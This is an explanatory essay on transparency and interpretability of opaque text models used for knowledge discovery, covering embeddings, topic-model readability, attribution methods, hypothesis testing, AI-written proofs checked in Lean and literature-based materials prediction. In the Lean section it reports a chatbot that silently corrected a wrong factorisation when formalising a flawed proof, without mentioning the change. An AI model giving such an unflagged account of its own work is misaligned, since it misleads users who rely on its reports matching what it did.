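# Transparency and interpretability of opaque text models used for knowledge discovery

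## Why discovery asks more of a text model than prediction does

Knowledge discovery is the search for patterns or facts that are true, new, useful and stated so that people can understand them. Researchers now do part of this search with neural text models. Many of these are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Others are smaller networks that turn a text into numbers or sort it into categories. In psychiatry, for example, researchers identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts by interpreting how a text model represented Facebook posts. Calderon and Reichart (2024) cite this case in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of why people want to interpret text models. Developers want to repair a model, businesses want to justify decisions and obey the law, society wants to know whether a model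 treats people fairly, and scientists want to learn the pattern that the model has picked up.

Text models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output. This is tolerable for many purposes. For example, a washing machine maker that receives thousands of complaints a month can use a classifier to send each one to the right department. The classifier only needs to be right often enough, because a clerk can forward the complaints it misroutes. Discovery also requires a description of the pattern found. Suppose a researcher at the same firm announces that complaints of a certain kind precede breakdowns. Until she says what kind, the engineers cannot look for the fault, a rival firm cannot check the claim against its own complaints, and nobody can tell whether the finding is new. A model that labels the right complaints "likely to break down" does not provide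 that description, however accurate it is.

### What a test score leaves open

The standard definition of knowledge discovery in databases comes from *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, 1996), which describes it as the non-trivial process of identifying "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". A valid pattern holds on new data with some degree of certainty. A novel one is new at least to the computer system and preferably to its user. A useful one brings some benefit, and an understandable one makes sense to people, if necessary after further processing. "Non-trivial" excludes simple calculations such as taking an average.

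Researchers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which they use only for testing. This accuracy is evidence of validity, and it can also help measure usefulness, because a firm can calculate how much money better predictions save. Fayyad and colleagues thought validity and usefulness could be measured, but called novelty and understandability "much more subjective". For understandability they offered only a rough measure, the length of the shortest description of the pattern. A classifier that predicts 95 percent of breakdowns may have learned only that customers who write "smoke" have a machine on fire, so a high score doesn't show that it has found anything new. Fayyad and colleagues also observed that describing patterns tends to matter more than prediction in knowledge discovery, whereas much of machine learning has the opposite priority.

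*Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan 2026), a lecture on methods, gives reasons why economists want a finding described in words. They want to carry a result into new settings, ask what would happen under a different policy, and understand mechanisms. A finding in words can also be taught. The lecture's leading example uses photographs. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would send to jail before trial. The mug shot was the most important predictor, over and above the charge, the prior record and demographic facts. Facial features named in earlier research left about 78 percent of the photograph's predictive signal unexplained. The algorithm predicted detention well, but this was not yet a discovery, because nobody could say what in the faces was associated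 with detention.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prediction-explanation gap" for cases where a model with access to all the data predicts better than one restricted to the features people have thought to specify. The gap is evidence that existing theory is incomplete, but it does not show what to add.

### Embeddings and the sources of opacity

Most methods in this field begin by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In a simplified example with two numbers per text, the complaint "brakes squeal" might become (0.9, 0.1), "grinding noise when I stop" (0.8, 0.2) and "refund never arrived" (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.99 for the two noise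 complaints and 0.22 for "brakes squeal" and "refund never arrived". The two noise complaints share no words, so a program that matched words would not have connected them.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their geometry often encodes meaning in surprising detail. In a well-known example that Dell and Rambachan repeat, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a point near "queen". But nobody assigned a meaning to any single number. In the toy example, the first number looks like "mechanical trouble" only because there are just two numbers and the author chose them. In a real embedding, one number usually mixes several unrelated concepts, and so does almost any direction through the space. A concept here is a property of a text that can be put in words, such as "mentions a noise". Sparse autoencoders are small networks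 meant to separate these concepts by re-expressing an embedding as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

This is opacity through complexity, and it would remain if every developer published everything. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show what is lost with a small example from Portuguese schools. An imaginary researcher predicts students' mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. A straight-line model gives

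predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade).

Both numbers can be interpreted. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should get about 10.5 in mathematics, and each further point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics. The researcher then fits a three-layer neural network to all the student attributes in the data, and the average squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain must come from the additional attributes, since the straight line used only one. However, the network's weights don't correspond to anything in the school. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Looking for single units that stand for single concepts doesn't help much either. In one image network, the same unit responded to bees, cat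 heads and car bodies.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle to interpreting a model. Singh, Inala and colleagues noted in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) that outsiders can often reach an LLM only through its provider's service, so they cannot use methods that need the model's weights or gradients. Such a model is called a closed model, as opposed to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and keep.

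Releasing a model's weights does not reveal its training data, which Singh and colleagues described as often unknown or inaccessible. Without the data, nobody can trace an output back to the texts that shaped it. This is a particular problem for discovery, because a correct answer may be recall if the training text included the outcome a researcher asks the model to predict, or a paper reporting the pattern she hopes to find.

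Transparency means disclosing what a model is, what its developers trained it on, which version ran and how researchers used its outputs. It addresses secrecy and unknown training data. Complexity requires interpretability, the degree to which people can understand what a model responds to and why. A developer can provide one without the other, as an older generation of text models shows.

### A visible procedure with unreadable output

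Before embeddings, researchers looking for patterns in a large body of text mostly counted words. Each document became a row in a table, each word became a column, and a regression gave every word a weight. Anyone could check the table and read the weights. But related words such as "squeal" and "grinding" sat in separate columns, and the counts ignored how a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Peng and colleagues describe researchers' choice as one between keywords and topics, which are readable but do not capture the range of concepts in a text, and embeddings, which capture more but cannot be read.

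Topic models were the most ambitious of the readable methods. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability that a given word turns up in a document is then

p(word | document) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document),

where the sum runs over all topics. If an article is 70 percent film and 30 percent commerce, and "movie" has probability 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the commerce topic, its probability in the article is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0143. The algorithm receives only the documents and the number of topics wanted, and works out both sets of probabilities from which words occur together. The researcher reads the most probable words in each topic and gives it a name. For years people assumed that the topics would make sense.

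In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested the assumption. They fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They set aside a fifth of the documents to measure prediction in the usual way, by how probable each model made the words in them. In the word-intrusion task, subjects saw six words in random order and had to find the intruder. Five were the most probable words of one topic. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it would not stand out just because it was rare. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", it is easy to pick out "apple", but when the five topic words are unrelated, subjects can only guess. Eight paid online workers did each job, and a topic's score was the share who picked the true intruder.

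Some topics did well, including one whose leading words were "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". But in another, which consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", 87.5 percent of the subjects chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

Across models and topic counts, models that scored better on the usual test, predicting unseen documents, tended to have less readable topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for some topics tending to appear together, generally predicted best, but its topics generally did worst with the human subjects. In a second task, subjects had to spot the topic that did not belong to a document, and better prediction again brought no better agreement with human judgement.

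Chang and colleagues themselves suggested that the correlated model did poorly because its intruders could come from a closely related topic, in which case a wrong choice is weak evidence about whether the five real words belong together. The subjects were also not specialists, and a historian of city government might know why taxis appeared in that list. Neither objection changes the main point. A topic model is about as transparent as a model can be, since every step is published arithmetic, but its output may still mean nothing to the people who have to use it, so someone has to test readability directly on readers.

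### Explaining the model and explaining the data

"Explanation" here can mean an account of how a model arrived at its outputs, or an account of a pattern in the data or in the world the data came from. The first kind should be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022) defines the second task as producing a readable sentence that relates given pairs of inputs and outputs. For pairs of numbers and their sums, an answer such as "Add the inputs" is right, however a network does the addition internally.

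An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be false about the subject being studied. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) retells the case of a classifier that separated photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves by detecting snow. The presence of snow explains the classifier's output but not how the animals differ. Snow is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the data at hand but is unrelated to what the researcher wants to study.

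A less familiar failure is the reverse, in which an explanation is wrong about the model but informative about the data. Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, which for a text usually means giving each word a score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of one such method, Shapley values, which come from game theory. In one version, an input gets credit only if changing it alone would change the model's output. In the other, correlated inputs share the credit. The researchers trained a model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. The first version gave body mass index no credit, while the second gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. That credit is wrong as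 a description of the model, but it is informative about the people in the survey, because body mass index is related to their risk of death.

Chen and colleagues argued that the right version depends on the purpose. Someone whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know which features raised this particular model's estimate of their risk. In tests on real loan applications, the researchers took the features that each version ranked highest and reset them to their average values. Resetting those picked by the version that is true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default far more. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug does not care about the particular model. To simulate this problem, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and built an artificial drug response from 40 genes chosen at random. The version that shares credit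 among correlated genes recovered more of the 40, because a model built to use few inputs will keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and it may drop the one that matters. This is good evidence for a simple case, in which the response was a sum of gene measurements with some noise, but real biology is seldom that simple.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the tension between attributions true to the model and those true to the data as well known, and adds that only the latter are available when nobody can query the model. Being true to the data does not make a claim causal. Most attribution methods measure association, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, and support conclusions about cause and effect only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. For example, complaints about noise may precede breakdowns that the noise did not cause.

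Researchers seem to differ on how much faithfulness discovery requires. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the auditor, who checks a model against known facts or norms, from the scientist, who trusts it in order to learn from it, and they want several rounds of auditing before the scientist relies on the model. Peng and colleagues seem to require less. They argue that once a method has produced a concept in words, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly, without the model's internal numbers, and will find out at that stage if a feature is unreliable.

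The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because they concern different uses of a model. The imaginary researcher in the Portuguese example gets her answer by averaging the neural network's predictions for all students with the same grade in Portuguese. Any error in the network therefore affects her answer, and she must estimate how large it might be. Her answer turns out to be trustworthy for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but shaky outside that range, where she has few students. A researcher who takes only a suggestion from the model, and then tests it on data, avoids this problem, but her data may still mislead her. If all the photographs come from a collection in which wolves stand in snow, "wolves are the ones in snow" will pass a test on held-out photographs from that collection, even though it is false of wolves in general. Finding the mistake takes photographs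 from somewhere else, or a person who knows about wolves.

### Four steps from texts to a tested claim

Dell and Rambachan describe four steps shared by many discovery methods that use a model only for suggestions: score the texts, contrast high scorers with low scorers, name the difference, and test the name on fresh data. For example, the washing-machine firm has 1,000 complaints and knows which machines broke down within three months. The researcher sets aside 400 complaints for the test and works with the other 600.

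She begins by giving each complaint a score. The crudest score is the outcome itself, 1 for a breakdown and 0 for none. The prediction of a model she trained on the 600 complaints is usually better, because it smooths out breakdowns unrelated to what the customer wrote. She could also use position along a direction in an embedding, or the activity of one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Either of these suits a firm with many complaints but few records of what happened next, since the embedding requires no outcomes.

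She then compares the 50 highest-scoring complaints with the 50 lowest-scoring ones. If old machines both break down more and attract longer letters, she should compare complaints about machines of the same age, or the differences she finds will reflect age. Ludwig and Mullainathan used a more refined method with photographs. They generated pairs of nearly identical artificial faces that differed in the predicted chance of detention. Dell and Rambachan knew of no clear example of anyone doing this with text. Moving an embedding in one direction changes several things at once, and asking an LLM to rewrite the complaint requires a description of the change, which is what the researcher is trying to find. Researchers who work with text therefore compare real documents.

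A person or an LLM then has to read the two piles and describe what separates them, and the two may pick out different features. Suppose the description is "mentions a noise that began after a repair". This is a hypothesis, a stated claim that a concept is related to an outcome, and the engineers can understand it without knowing anything about the model.

She then tests the claim on the 400 complaints she had locked away. Suppose 80 of them mention a noise that began after a repair, and 20 of those machines broke down, compared with 32 of the other 320. The breakdown rates are 25 percent and 10 percent, and the 15-point difference is the evidence for the claim. In the mug-shot study, people compared the pairs of faces and named "well-groomed" as one difference. New raters then judged held-out photographs. Detention rates in the most and least well-groomed quarters differed by 5.5 percentage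 points, slightly more than the 4.8-point difference between violent and nonviolent arrests. A second round produced "heavy-faced". Together, the two new features and all the older ones accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the algorithm's predictions from the photographs.

If the locked complaints have played no part in the first three steps, it does not matter how the hypothesis arose, even if an opaque model suggested it. This is the best argument for using opaque models in discovery, but it fails if the test data were part of an LLM's training data, because they were then never held out. A method that proposes many hypotheses will also get some past the test by chance. Of 100 false hypotheses, about five will pass at the usual 5 percent threshold. Researchers therefore have to use a stricter threshold as the number of candidates grows, which can rule out nearly all of them.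 In one case that Dell and Rambachan report, 13 of 3,296 candidates survived the correction.

The test also requires someone to label each of the 400 complaints by whether it mentions a noise that began after a repair. Two people can compare their readings of the phrase and argue over the doubtful cases. If an LLM does the labelling, the test still depends on an opaque model, and the model's mistakes directly affect the 15 points.

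## Mathematical proofs written by language models

In mathematics, testing a model's suggestion does not require an opaque model. Other people can check a proof line by line, and its validity does not depend on how its author came up with it, so mathematics is where opacity should do the least harm. On November 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, and its competitor OpenAI released another a few hours later. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's LLM, found the first proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code that let a computer check it. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. When the paper appeared, no mathematician had gone through the proof.

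### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the products.

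A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. Gaussian elimination is a shortcut that computes the determinant of a table that size in a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists.

To make this precise, Valiant considered algebraic circuits. These are recipes that start from the entries of the table and some constants, and then only add and multiply, reusing intermediate results as often as they like. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sets out the definitions on the blog Computational Complexity, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that small circuits can compute, where "small" means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size n, such as n³. VNP also contains sums of exponentially many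 of these polynomials. The permanent is one such sum, and if small circuits could compute it, they could compute everything else in VNP too. Anthropic's paper proves that for large n a circuit for the permanent needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is some positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the count eventually overtakes n³, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. It does so very slowly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the exponent would reach 2 at n = 256 and 3 only at about 134 million. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. The best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so a wide gap remains between what a circuit must use and what anyone knows how to achieve.

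Many researchers saw the conjecture as a step towards settling P versus NP, the still-open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow points out that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a limit on these circuits does not necessarily apply to ordinary computation. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, the result interests mostly complexity theorists for now.

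### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

Both companies published their proofs in Lean as well as in English. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of an argument follows from the steps before it. A proof for human readers skips steps the author finds obvious, but a Lean proof must include every step, "no matter how trivial", as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally demand.

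Lean has had a bug in the core that checks proofs, but most of the concern is about whether theorems are stated correctly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries that someone will code a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement is false if it is written in Lean for "natural numbers", because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

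An error that makes the formal statement false would come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that leaves the statement true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. For example, if the Lean definition of an algebraic circuit left out the reuse of intermediate results, the theorem would apply only to a more restricted kind of circuit. Lean would still accept the proof, but Valiant's conjecture would remain open. Only a person who knows what Valiant meant can rule out such an error, by reading the definitions.

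The amount of reading this takes varies widely. The company Axiom used an AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, according to the Xena post, whose author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong list would make the theorem false.

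Sometimes it is easy to see that a paper's Lean code does not match its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but someone who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

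Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the formal proof, not the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

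Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it reaches its bound by a different calculation. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary peer review. Aaronson has little patience with people who call a proof fallacious because of slight differences between the Lean and written versions. He is right about the theorem, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper.

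### Duede's argument that opacity can be harmless

None of these checks requires knowing how Claude works. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives a general argument for why that is acceptable. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people weigh the reasons for believing it. If scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, the reasons for believing it lie inside the network, where nobody can assess them. If they use the output only to decide where to look, and justify what they find by other means, they don't need to understand the network.

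Duede's first case comes from the theory of knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. They then worked out which measurements affected the network's error most, and three stood out. From these the mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that it was related to the signature. They built awkward knots that broke the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved that

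|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

for every hyperbolic knot, where c is a constant and the volume and injectivity radius are further geometric measurements. The proof does not mention the network. One might object that finding the three measurements was already a piece of interpretation. Duede replies that the researchers could have found them by trying out combinations of inputs, so the shortcut only saved computing time.

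In the second case, geophysicists divided the planet into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock following an earthquake. They scored predictions by a common measure, the probability that a model ranks a random block with an aftershock above a random block without one. Guessing scores 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's map of predictions with maps of known physical quantities. They found three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant.

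The aftershock case supports Duede less strongly. The knot theorem has been proved, whereas the three stress quantities were candidates because they matched the network's predictions. If the network had relied on a shortcut, they might have matched the shortcut. Duede answers that geophysicists justify the revised theory in their usual way, by its fit with physical principles and its success in predicting aftershocks. This argument is sound as long as they test the theory on aftershocks that were not used in the search.

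Claude did more than either network because it both found the result and wrote the justification. The proof still meets Duede's condition that people justify a claim by means distinct from those that produced it, since Lean checks the proof without using Claude. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, draws on Duede and concludes that in such cases the independent check makes the result reliable, while the model only makes the search more efficient. He makes an exception for cases where it matters how many solutions the model missed, since checking the ones it found gives no information about the rest.

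Scorzato and Duede classify the prediction of protein structures differently. Scorzato lists it as a use in discovery, while Duede cites it as a case where the network's output is itself the finding. Which of them is right presumably depends on whether a laboratory later measures the protein. There is no such doubt about a Lean proof, because it comes already checked by Lean.

### Verified results that few people understand

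In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan asks whether people can use a model they do not understand to understand a phenomenon. She answers that they often can. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She later argued that opacity is largely an external problem, and that what counts is the high-level features a model relies on, not the details of its workings. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow illustrates this, since even a complete account of its weights would not have made it a source of knowledge about wolves.

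Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions how far we can rely on this idea. On Sullivan's view, a model with a poorly supported link shows only how a phenomenon could come about, much as a toy model does. The answer also depends on what "understanding" means. Someone who knows from a well-supported model that shear stress is related to aftershocks understands something about earthquakes. But if understanding means being able to explain why the two are related, the model's complexity may matter after all, because she may be unable to find the reason in it.

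On Sullivan's account, a checked proof should be an easy case, because hardly any uncertainty about the link remains once somebody has confirmed that the Lean statement is Valiant's conjecture. However, many researchers say they do not understand the new proofs. When OpenAI released its papers in October, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, thought the proof read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and that nobody could read the paper without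 help from AI. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP was somewhat easier to understand. Within a day Fortnow could outline its strategy, which splits the problem into two cases and handles each with a known kind of argument.

A reader can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls checking all of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

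These complaints partly support Sullivan, because nobody in the debate is asking to see the weights of Claude or of OpenAI's model, and the weights would probably not help. However, Sullivan was writing about networks that represent a phenomenon, as the aftershock network does, and Claude is not a model of matrices. A solid link has also not been enough for understanding, because a proof can be too long or too badly written to follow.

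Duede's argument about justification holds up, but it doesn't address understanding, which came almost as a by-product in his two cases. The mathematicians understood the knot theorem because they had invented the natural slope, seen their first conjecture fail and written the proof themselves. When a model does all of this, people have to work separately to understand the result after it is already known.

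Fortnow points out that people did not write crystal-clear proofs before AI either, and admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous results and trusted those who had read them. AI can also help explain proofs. At Fortnow's request, Claude wrote a more readable version of the Unique Games proof. Aaronson reports that three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then verified the argument themselves and simplified it. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts of the October proofs too, but thinks it will take time. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that mathematicians can learn from research on how programmers come to understand unfamiliar code, since a proof in Lean is also a kind of program.

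The Oxford mathematician András Juhász does not think mathematics should slow down in the meantime. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that ask authors for evidence that they understand their work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. By November 2026 the public list showed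 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

The video adds an explanation from the author, which Lean cannot supply, but it is a weak test because the author can recite an explanation that a model wrote. Questions from an expert would be harder to prepare for, but there may not be enough experts for 1,665 papers. Public submission may be more effective, because an author who cannot answer questions about a paper now risks embarrassment before the whole field, not just a few anonymous reviewers.

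### What a checked proof leaves out about its origins

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. It shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solves one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. A dispute over credit followed (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

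Both accounts are compatible with the same Lean file, which contains definitions and deductions and would be identical whether the idea came from the model, a published paper or a conference remark. A bibliography helps identify the source only if it is accurate, and Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper often irrelevant and confusing.

Better evidence would be a dated record of what OpenAI's staff told the agents, which documents the agents consulted, and whether customers' prompts had entered the training data. Only OpenAI is in a position to keep such a record. It could still be incomplete, because hearing that a method works can save a researcher months, and a remark like that may go unrecorded. The VP ≠ VNP proofs raise a milder version of the question. Aaronson's first impression was that the two papers used similar techniques. One might expect this if both models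 had learned from the same literature, but neither Lean file could confirm that they had.

This affects who deserves credit and what the result shows about AI, but not whether the theorem is true. If the agents found the method unaided, that is much stronger evidence of what models can discover by themselves than if someone had pointed them towards it.

For a theorem to count as knowledge, researchers have to publish the complete formal proof, with definitions that a specialist can compare with the intended claim. If they do, the model can be closed and nobody needs to interpret it. For people to understand why the theorem holds, someone also has to write an explanation and be able to answer questions about it. Claims about who or what made the discovery need a record of the model version, the instructions it received and the earlier work it had access to. Researchers have to keep this record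 during the work because they cannot reconstruct it from the proof.

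## Predicting new materials from published abstracts

To establish what a material does, someone has to make it and measure it. Chemists can name far more compounds than they can make, so a list of which to try first is useful even if many entries turn out to be wrong. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, published in *Nature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) drew up such a list using only the abstracts of published papers. This use of neural text models began with their study. LLMs have long since overtaken their model, but the researchers knew exactly which abstracts they had trained it on, while people who use an LLM seldom know its training data in such detail.

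### Ranking formulas by closeness to a word

The researchers collected about 3.3 million abstracts, published between 1922 and 2018 in more than 1,000 journals. They kept the 1.5 million that a classifier marked as relevant to inorganic materials and trained Word2vec on them. Word2vec is a small neural network that learns to predict which words occur near a given word. It gives every word an embedding of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar embeddings. Chemical formulas count as words. The network received no chemical information apart from the text, yet the five formulas with embeddings closest to that of LiCoO₂, a cathode material for lithium-ion batteries, were all lithium-ion cathode materials.

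A thermoelectric material turns a difference in temperature into electricity. Since formulas and ordinary words share one space, the researchers could rank formulas by their closeness to "thermoelectric". Word2vec gives each word two lists of numbers, one for predicting nearby words and one for being predicted. The ranking compares the first list for "thermoelectric" with the second list for each formula, so a high score means that the formula is likely to appear near that word. Some formulas scored high although no abstract had mentioned them together with "thermoelectric" or a related term, and the researchers treated these as predictions.

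The researchers first compared the predictions with physics calculations not used in training. They had calculated the power factor, an important component of thermoelectric performance that combines a material's conductivity with the voltage it produces per degree, for 7,663 formulas that had never appeared with a thermoelectric term. The ten formulas the text model ranked highest averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, against 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the text ranking agreed with the measured power factors better than the calculations did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.31 for the calculations. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the abstracts had probably already discussed many of the 83 as thermoelectrics.

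### Testing the ranking on later papers

To test whether the method would have worked in the past, the researchers trained 18 sets of embeddings, each using only abstracts published before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018. They took the 50 highest-ranked unstudied formulas from each set and counted a hit when one of them later appeared in the literature alongside a thermoelectric term. On average, a predicted material was eight times as likely to become a hit within five years as an unstudied material picked at random.

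Random materials are a weak baseline for judging the predictions, because many of them could never work as thermoelectrics. Most thermoelectrics have a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have, and any chemist would look for one. A fairer comparison is with random materials that have a calculated band gap, and the predictions did three times as well as those.

The hits among the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 varied in strength. Researchers reported CuGaTe₂ as a thermoelectric in 2012, and by 2019 it was among the best available. Papers suggested that ReS₂ and CdIn₂Te₄ were good thermoelectrics, but only eight or nine years after they would have entered the list. Nobody had studied HgZnTe or SmInO₃, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

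Even with a known corpus, it is hard to be sure that a prediction is new. The researchers searched by hand for the first 150 predictions made from the full set of abstracts, and found 48 of them in thermoelectric papers that their corpus did not include. This is good evidence for the ranking, which identified these materials without those papers, but it also means that about a third of the predictions were already known.

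### What the context words explain

Tshitoyan and colleagues could show why a formula was close to a word it had never appeared with. Their third-ranked prediction, CsAgGa₂Se₄, tends to occur near "chalcogenide", "band gap", "optoelectronic" and "photovoltaic applications". These words are in turn close to "thermoelectric", because many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides (compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), most have a band gap, and the same materials often suit optoelectronic and photovoltaic uses. They drew these connections as a graph, with thicker lines for greater similarity.

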